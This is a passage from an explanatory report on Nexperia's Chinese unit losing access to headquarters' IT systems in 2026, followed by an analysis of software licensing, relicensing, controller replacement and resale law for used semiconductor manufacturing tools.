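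The unit named one production process that suffered, the "SAP order-to-production process for customer-supplied wafers", as quoted by Wang, Howe and Sterling of Reuters. The plant had come to rely on such wafers after headquarters stopped delivering wafers itself. Some carmakers bought wafers from the Hamburg fab and shipped them to Dongguan themselves, which saved them from having to approve a different part, according to 芯智讯's *中国安世独立后，荷兰安世如何填补70%产能缺口？* (2026), a Chinese summary of an investigation by the Dutch newspaper *NRC*. Before the plant can work on such a delivery, someone has to turn it into a production order that specifies the product, quantity and owner.

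Headquarters gave its reasons in a statement on 9 March (Nexperia, 2026). It accused the unit's managers of having separated their computers from the company's network since the last quarter of 2025. It also alleged that they had created unauthorised email addresses, introduced an unapproved collaboration platform, removed hard disks from laptops, and moved more than 100 computers and other devices needed for production to a network domain outside the company's control. Headquarters described its response as protective measures in line with company policy.

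China's commerce ministry had already sided with the unit on 7 March, according to GDN Online and Xinhua's *China cautions Nexperia over actions threatening chip supply chain* (2026).

| | Headquarters | Chinese unit | Commerce ministry |
|---|---|---|---|
| What headquarters did | Took protective IT measures | Disabled all office accounts in China | Disabled office accounts en masse |
| Effect on production | Locked no manufacturing systems; the unit fixed side effects within hours | Disrupted some processes; most operations had resumed by 6 March | "Seriously disrupted" production and operation |
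| Who is responsible | The unit's managers, for separating their computers | Headquarters | Headquarters, including for any new chip shortage |

The first two versions of events conflict less than they seem to. SAP doesn't normally run the machines on a production line, so headquarters could have blocked orders without locking any manufacturing system. Headquarters also rejects a stronger claim than the one Reuters quotes. According to headquarters, the unit said it couldn't communicate or resume production, but the unit wrote in its notice that basic production was continuing. Headquarters doesn't deny in its statement that it disabled the accounts. The main factual disagreement is whether the disruption lasted hours or days, and no independent record has settled it.

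The ministry's description is harsher than the unit's own. It came from a government that was pressing the Dutch side to make concessions, and the published extracts add no technical detail.

Headquarters had a plausible security reason to act. It couldn't check or patch computers on a network it no longer managed, and an infected computer could have endangered the rest of the company. But this justifies disconnecting those 100 or so devices better than it justifies locking out every employee in China. The statement also doesn't explain why headquarters waited until March, at least two months after the separation began.

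### How much output the lockout cost

Output had fallen long before the lockout, mainly for lack of wafers. At a product launch in August 2026, the unit's chief executive, Zhang Qiuming, said of the crisis, "We had orders, clients and trust — but no wafers to process." China Daily's *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (2026) quotes him and reports the unit's claim that it had delivered more than 40 billion chips in 11 months.

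The head of Nexperia's Chinese unit said that about 70 percent of the company's shipments came from Dongguan before the dispute (Yicai Global, *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*, 2026). That would be roughly 77 billion chips a year, or 71 billion in 11 months, so deliveries fell about 31 billion, or 43 percent, short of the old rate.

Even if the lockout had stopped the plant completely for three days, which is worse than the unit's notice suggests, the plant would have lost about 0.6 billion chips at the old rate, or 2 percent of the shortfall. The rest must have had other causes, mainly the missing wafers and, in the autumn of 2025, China's export ban.

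This calculation relies on the unit's delivery figure, but its managers and owner have given inconsistent accounts of the period that figure covers. The Economic Observer's *摆脱荷兰，安世中国“重生”* (2026) quotes the unit's chief commercial officer as saying that it delivered more than 11 billion chips in less than a month during the crisis. Dongguan's old rate was only 6.4 billion a month, so many of the chips probably came from stock. But in May 2026 Wingtech's chair gave the same 11 billion as the total since mid-October, according to 中金在线's *安世中国：被断供8个月后，供应链已实现独立闭环* (2026).

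The chair's version is hard to believe because it would mean that the unit delivered the other 29 billion in the next three months, at about 10 billion a month. Yicai still described the plant's recovery as gradual in September. If the commercial officer is right, the unit delivered the 29 billion over about ten months, at less than half the old rate. That would fit a plant that first used up its stock and then ran short of wafers.

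There may also have been an earlier system failure. Zhang Qiuming mentioned systems going offline and headquarters' data becoming inaccessible together with the October 2025 wafer cut-off, but most staff evidently kept their accounts until March. He may have been combining events that were months apart, or headquarters may have cut off some shared data in the autumn without closing the accounts. Nobody has published a date for such a data cut-off or linked it to a measured loss of output.

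The Chinese unit took far longer to replace the wafers than the accounts. The Hamburg and Manchester fabs could together make about 59,000 wafers a month (200 mm equivalent), according to Time Weekly's *安世“分家”近一年内情：5.9万片/月海外晶圆断供，国内12英寸晶圆产能接棒* (2026). The Chinese unit looked for alternatives from late 2025 and reached an agreement with a Chinese fab around the end of March. It began early production on that fab's 300 mm wafers in July and August, about nine months after the European deliveries stopped. It had a head start because it had begun moving some products to 300 mm wafers years before.

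The Chinese fab makes about 36,000 wafers a month. Each is 300 mm wide and has 2.25 times the area of a 200 mm wafer, so the output equals about 81,000 of the smaller wafers by area, more than the two European fabs make. But the Chinese fab was already running above its rated capacity, and the share of its output that goes to Nexperia's unit isn't public.

### The systems the unit built for itself

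If headquarters' account is right, the unit's own email, collaboration platform and network domain were at least partly in place before the lockout, which may be why it recovered so quickly. The notice to customers mentioned an emergency plan but didn't specify whether staff entered orders by hand or switched to a program they had already prepared. Working by hand would have been hard to sustain, since the unit makes more than 10,000 types of device.

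The unit has since rebuilt its finance system, according to the Economic Observer, and asks foreign as well as Chinese customers to pay in renminbi. It has also opened an online shop where customers can check stock and prices and place orders. The newspaper doesn't report when the unit rebuilt the finance system or which software the system uses.

In May 2026, about seven months after the wafer cut-off and 12 weeks after the lockout, Wingtech's chair announced that the unit's independent operating system was basically complete. The Chinese word translated as "system", *体系*, also covers organisation, and the chair was describing management, research and marketing teams based in China with the authority to make their own decisions. These intervals therefore don't show how long it took to replace the software. *Nexperia China meldet Durchbruch nach niederländischem Lieferstopp* (任, 2026) likewise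 describes an independent operating infrastructure as the first of three stages in the recovery, before the contracts for Chinese wafers, but names no programs.

It is also unknown whether the plant replaced its MES. The plant probably didn't lose this system in March, because replacing one usually takes many months and the unit reported within three days that most operations had resumed.

### Headquarters lost its view of the plant too

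Nexperia's headquarters also depended on its Chinese subsidiaries for their financial information. In October 2026, it said it had received no substantive response to its requests for this information, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia says requests for China financial data met no substantive response* (2026). Nexperia published its 2025 results almost eleven months after the year ended, partly because it had to remove those subsidiaries from its accounts.

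Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (1 December 2026) reports that headquarters no longer controls five Chinese subsidiaries and has excluded them from its accounts since 1 October 2025. The $1.18 billion mostly reflects the loss of whole businesses, so it doesn't show how much the lockout cost.

Headquarters is replacing the lost plant with machines and people more than with software. It is spending over 300 million euros to expand its factory in Malaysia, which it expects to have capacity for 70 to 90 billion chips a year by early 2027. Nexperia used to make roughly that many in China.

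The separation may become permanent. 中华网's *安世半导体控制权争议再起波澜 20亿美元索赔压顶* (2026) reports that a court-appointed administrator has proposed leaving the Chinese business with Wingtech and giving outside investors control of the rest. Wingtech is willing to talk but rejects a plan led by the administrator alone. Nexperia's headquarters is suing Wingtech for 2 billion dollars, partly because the Chinese unit set up its own supply chain. Seyfferth's *Wingtech will Nexperia-Beschluss des Amsterdamer Gerichts anfechten* (2026) reports that Wingtech said in mid-November it would contest an Amsterdam court decision.

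### Applying the case to a fab

A fab might cope with losing its business-planning software more easily than the Dongguan assembly plant did. An assembly plant typically finishes a batch within days or a couple of weeks, so it soon needs new orders. If wafers spend 75 days in a fab, the fab still has about 96 percent of its usual work in progress after three days without new orders, and its MES already holds the instructions for processing those wafers.

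Losing an MES that runs on the parent's servers would be far worse, but the Dongguan case provides no evidence about that. Most sealed or half-assembled chips can wait while staff restore a system, but some wafers can't wait between steps. Staff would also find it much harder to direct a fab's long production route from paper records.

The parent may also hold the fab's process documents and the data behind its recipes. Recipes stored on the tools would still run after a lockout, but engineers might not be able to look up why a setting was chosen or how a sister fab fixed the same fault. The harm would build gradually, as when a toolmaker withdraws its engineers.

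A fab can protect itself by keeping the MES and its data on site, with local administrators and sign-ins that work without an outside connection. Many parent companies would accept this as ordinary protection against a network failure. Arranging this is much harder once a dispute has begun, because headquarters may treat the preparations as a security breach, as Nexperia's did, and restrict access sooner.

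## Resold tools and software licences that do not transfer

The buyer of a used tool may have no right to use its software from the start, unlike Nexperia's Chinese staff, whose head office locked them out of software they were already using. The first owner can usually sell the machine but not the licence for the programs inside it. Dorsch, in *Secondary Equipment Market Stays Strong*, reports an industry estimate of 6 billion dollars for the trade in used tools in 2010. Namdar and Saénz (2024), in *The Potential Role of the Secondary Market for Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, cite a more recent figure of at least 10 billion a year.

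Suppose a fab in Arizona sells a ten-year-old ion implanter to a broker, who resells it to a fab in Malaysia. The American toolmaker Axcelis built the implanter and sold it on terms similar to its current ones.

### The sale to the broker

The Arizona fab owns the implanter's hardware and may sell it. But under Axcelis' *Product Sales Terms and Conditions* (2024), the software licence does not pass to a new owner, who must get one from Axcelis. The same goes for third-party software that Axcelis includes in the tool.

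On a plain reading, the broker needs a licence too. Without one, the broker may store and ship the implanter but not switch it on to show that it works. *Secondary Market*, a buyer's checklist from the industry association SEMI, strongly recommends inspecting a used tool and includes a sample run among the checks. The Malaysian fab would do best to ask for that run while the implanter is still in Arizona and covered by the seller's licence.

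The seller also has to clean up the tool, which normally includes deleting its recipes because they are trade secrets. For a KLA inspection tool, the seller must also delete KLA's software unless KLA has confirmed in writing that the new owner has signed and paid for a licence. KLA may audit customers twice a year, and a seller that left the software in place owes the licence fees. If those fees exceed 10 percent of what the seller paid under the software terms in the audited period, KLA may end all the seller's licences under those terms, including those for tools it still runs, so a cautious fab will erase the disk.

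A resold tool may also come without its manuals. Axcelis treats manuals, schematics and support bulletins as confidential, and the seller needs Axcelis's written consent to pass them on. Applied Materials' *Semiconductor Equipment, Parts and Service Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2025) forbid customers to share such documents with contractors that sell chipmaking equipment, parts or service, a group that would include many brokers.

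### What the new owner has to ask for

The Malaysian fab now needs a software licence from Axcelis. If it also wants the rest of the warranty, the seller must ask Axcelis for consent and identify the new owner and its location. Axcelis decides case by case, in line with export controls and at its sole discretion.

Other toolmakers have similar rules, though a large customer can negotiate better ones.

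| Toolmaker | Does the software licence pass to the new owner? | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Axcelis | No | The new owner gets licences from Axcelis |
| KLA | No | The new owner signs and pays, or the seller deletes the software |
| Applied Materials | No | The standard terms set out no procedure for a resale |
| Lam Research | No | The new owner gets a licence from Lam |
| Delta Design, in its contract with Intel | Yes | Intel keeps no copies for that tool, and the new owner accepts the licence terms |

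The entry for Lam comes from an executive Dorsch interviewed. The last row comes from Intel's (2007) contract with Delta Design, whose machines handle finished chips during testing. Under that contract, even the warranties survive a resale. It shows that a toolmaker can let its software transfer with the machine, but Delta Design was selling to one of the world's largest chipmakers.

None of these toolmakers states a relicensing fee in these documents, and there seems to be no reliable public figure. In a made-up example, a working implanter is worth 2 million dollars to the Malaysian fab and costs 300,000 to install. The fab can then pay the broker up to 1.7 million, but only 1.3 million if it must also buy a licence for 400,000. The Arizona fab may therefore bear much of the fee through a lower sale price, even though it pays Axcelis nothing.

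The terms neither oblige Axcelis to grant the licence nor limit what it can charge. Axcelis' basic licence excludes options, so the new owner may have to pay again for an option that the first owner bought, and it isn't allowed to bypass the keys that lock the others. Axcelis has no duty to give technical help to an owner without a warranty or a service contract. Applied Materials' warranty doesn't cover a tool that the customer has sold, and the new owner can't count on getting Applied's locked diagnostic programs.

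### Getting the tool to run

If the seller left the original computer and disk in place, the implanter may well start without anyone's permission, because a key tied to that computer would still match it. The new owner would be running the software without a licence, and Axcelis might find out only when asked for a repair.

An erased disk is much harder to deal with. The fab needs a version of the software that suits this implanter's hardware, any keys, and the machine's own settings, such as the exact positions where the robot picks up wafers and the corrections for each sensor. Settings copied from another implanter won't work because they differ slightly between machines. Engineers have to measure them again, often with service routines that only the toolmaker can open.

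Old computers in used tools cause further problems. Infineon's *Wafer Fabrication Equipment*, a list of used tools for sale from the German chipmaker, includes a 150 mm wafer tool whose chemistry computer is "not original" and for which no spare parts are available. If the toolmaker ties its licence keys to a computer's identity, as Cimetrix does with its connectivity software, a replacement computer needs a new key, and an owner without a licence is in a weak position to request one.

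Buyers often can't discover these problems before they buy. Namdar and Saénz found that sellers and brokers share little about a used tool's condition or repair history. Only 36 of the 177 lithography equipment listings they collected gave even a location.

The dealer ADP Dynamics says in its *Terms and Conditions of Sale* that installation typically takes four to eight weeks. Once the tool runs, the fab still has to develop recipes and qualify them for its products, which would take additional time.

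### Replacement controllers

A fab that can't license the original controller may be able to replace it. An independent engineering company connects the tool's existing chamber, pumps, valves and robot to new computers. It writes software that operates these parts in the right order and supports the SECS/GEM messages that the factory's computers use. The company can start from a commercial software framework, as some toolmakers do.

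The engineers' new software needs no licence from the toolmaker if they haven't copied the old programs, though the toolmaker might still claim that the engineers used its patents or trade secrets.

This is most practical for simple, old tools. The temperature in a furnace changes over seconds, so an ordinary industrial controller can hold it steady. An implanter is harder because its software has to keep the beam stable and spread the dose evenly over the wafer. This cannot yet be done for a modern scanner because its stages must move so fast and so precisely.

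The engineers can't reproduce the toolmaker's control algorithms exactly, because they have at most the compiled code. They can write their own and tune them by experiment, but a plasma that ignites half a second later may etch differently, so the fab would have to qualify every recipe again. It may also have to retype the recipes, because the new controller may not read the old files. The toolmaker's diagnostic programs and later fixes won't work with the new software.

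Replacing only some of a tool's computers could still leave the remaining programs unlicensed, because Applied Materials by default doesn't license its software for use on equipment that a third party has modified.

*Pirates Abound*, by KDF, a small American maker of tools that deposit metal films, warns buyers about reverse-engineered machines. KDF advises them to check whether the system is one of a kind, whether it meets safety standards, and whether the seller can support it. KDF is trying to win business from these sellers, but its concern about one-of-a-kind systems is sound. If only one small company understands the new controller, the fab depends on that company instead of the original toolmaker.

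Some toolmakers license outside partners to do this work. Silicon Semiconductor describes partners that use the original parts and designs to re-engineer old systems. The fab gets a better-informed repair, but again needs the toolmaker's cooperation.

### Resale rights in Europe and the United States

A contract term that forbids transfer isn't always enforceable. In *UsedSoft v Oracle* (2012), the European Union's highest court considered a German company that resold surplus licences for Oracle's database software, though the licences were non-transferable. The court held that a vendor which supplies a copy of a program, with the right to use it indefinitely in return for a fee, has sold that copy. If the first sale took place in the EU, the vendor can't use copyright to stop a resale.

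The ruling would fit the sale of a tool from one German fab to another, because the embedded licence is usually perpetual and its price is normally included in the tool's. The new owner could use the copy on the tool, including any fixes the first owner installed under a support contract, as long as the first owner kept no working copy.

Axcelis could argue that the first sale took place outside the EU, because it delivers its tools at its own plant, where ownership passes to the buyer. The fab could answer that Axcelis licensed the software for use at a named site in Germany. A toolmaker could also argue that no copy is left to resell if the seller has erased the disk. In *Ranks and Vasiļevičs* (2016), the same court held that a seller whose original disk is damaged or lost can't pass on its backup copy without the vendor's permission.

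KLA's American terms require a customer with a legal right to transfer the software to give KLA three weeks' notice, during which KLA may offer an alternative. But even a fab that won every legal point would get only the right to run the existing copy. The *UsedSoft* ruling doesn't require a vendor to sell the new owner updates, options or support.

American law is less favourable to the new owner. In *Vernor v Autodesk* (2010), a man had bought used copies of Autodesk's design software from an architecture firm and was selling them on eBay. A federal appeals court held that the firm had never owned its copies, so it couldn't pass on a right to resell them. A customer only holds a licence, the court decided, if the vendor

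- states that it is granting a licence,
- significantly restricts transfers, and
- imposes notable restrictions on use.

The standard terms of Applied Materials, KLA and Axcelis all appear to meet this test. If the implanter went to a fab in Oregon instead of Malaysia, its new owner would probably infringe copyright by running the software without a new licence.

The ruling binds federal trial courts in nine western states, including California, Oregon and Arizona. Courts elsewhere may decide differently. In *Krause v Titleserv* (2005), an appeals court in New York gave more weight to whether the customer had paid a substantial sum and could keep the copy for ever. A fab that had paid millions for a tool and its software would have a better case under that approach. In Malaysia, the fab's right to run the software would depend mainly on Malaysian law.

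No court appears to have applied any of these rulings to a resold chipmaking tool. A new owner has little reason to seek such a ruling if it relies on the toolmaker for parts.

### Bypassing a lock to repair a tool

A separate American law, section 1201 of the copyright code, forbids bypassing technical locks that control access to software. A licence key or a service password could be such a lock. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years, on the advice of the Copyright Office.

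One proposal in 2024 would have created a DMCA exemption for repairing commercial and industrial equipment generally. NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that advises on these exemptions, supported it, but the Copyright Office agreed only to an exemption for equipment that shops and restaurants use to prepare food, according to Mondaq's *Final Rule on DMCA Grants Circumvention Exemptions*. That exemption lets a restaurant bypass the lock on a broken ice-cream machine, but it does not cover a fab's etcher.

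The next exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. On 28 October, the U.S. Copyright Office sorted the new proposals into ten classes, including one for repair with several subclasses (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). Supporters must file their first comments by 7 December 2026 and opponents by 22 February 2027.

Toolmakers would probably oppose an exemption that covered their machines. Makers of medical equipment have fought the exemption covering their devices in court, as Judge Childs recounts in a federal appeals court opinion. Opposition to renewing that exemption has also led the Copyright Office to review it again.

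An exemption would be of limited help to a fab. The existing repair exemptions define repair as restoring a device to its original specifications, so a fab couldn't use a similar one to unlock an option it hadn't bought. Selling a product for bypassing the locks would still be illegal, so each fab might have to find its own way around them.

In *Storage Technology v Custom Hardware* (2005), an appeals court lifted a preliminary order against an independent repair company that had bypassed a password on tape-storage machines to read their fault codes. The court relied partly on a rule in American law that lets a machine's owner start up its software for maintenance. That rule could help a fab diagnose a used tool, but it doesn't cover running production afterwards. The court also held that bypassing a lock is illegal only if it is connected to copyright infringement, a view that the appeals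 court for the western states rejected in 2010.

### Why toolmakers want control

Toolmakers have safety reasons to know who owns their machines. An implanter uses high voltages and toxic gases and can give off radiation, so a careless installation could injure someone. Export rules are another good reason, because an American toolmaker needs to know whether the new owner is on the Entity List before it sends software or a licence key.

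Toolmakers also worry about trade secrets. Namdar and Saénz list, as one obstacle to the used market, the fear that sensitive components will reach competitors. Erasing the software offers some protection, but a competitor that buys the tool can still take the hardware apart.

Lam's executive defended the fee by pointing to the company's continuing investment in its software. That is a good reason to charge for updates, but a weaker one to charge again for an old version that one fab has stopped using and another wants to use.

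Buyers complain of being locked in to one supplier. Namdar and Saénz describe how a chipmaker builds its process around one supplier's technology, which gives that supplier a monopoly and restricts the resale of refurbished tools. They add that used tools could bring competition to markets with few suppliers. A toolmaker that sets the relicensing fee can limit that competition, but it has some reason to keep the fee moderate, because everyone who buys a resold tool is a customer for parts and service.

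### Buying from the toolmaker

A fab can avoid most of these problems by buying a used tool from the company that made it. ASML has bought back PAS 5500 scanners since 1997. Its staff at factories in Taiwan and the Netherlands take each machine apart, clean and repair the modules, and rebuild it to its original specifications. ASML then sells it with a new warranty. It also refurbishes early models from its newer XT and NXT ranges to an agreed level of performance.

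ASML doesn't mention software licences in its description of the programme. But a licence almost certainly comes with the scanner, because ASML controls the rights to its software and is selling a machine that is meant to work. The buyer also gets continued support for the PAS 5500 from ASML. Many of these scanners go to makers of sensors and optical chips, some of whom use wafers as small as 75 mm.

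The buyer gives up some bargaining power in return, because ASML decides which machines to refurbish and what to charge, and it doesn't publish prices. The Dutch export controls on immersion scanners also apply to used machines.

Applied Materials also sells refurbished tools, and by default asks for 30 percent of the price when it accepts the order. More toolmakers are starting to buy back old machines and slowly improving support for old software, according to an article in Silicon Semiconductor about Moov, an online marketplace for used tools. Moov works with toolmakers on these programmes and has an interest in promoting them.
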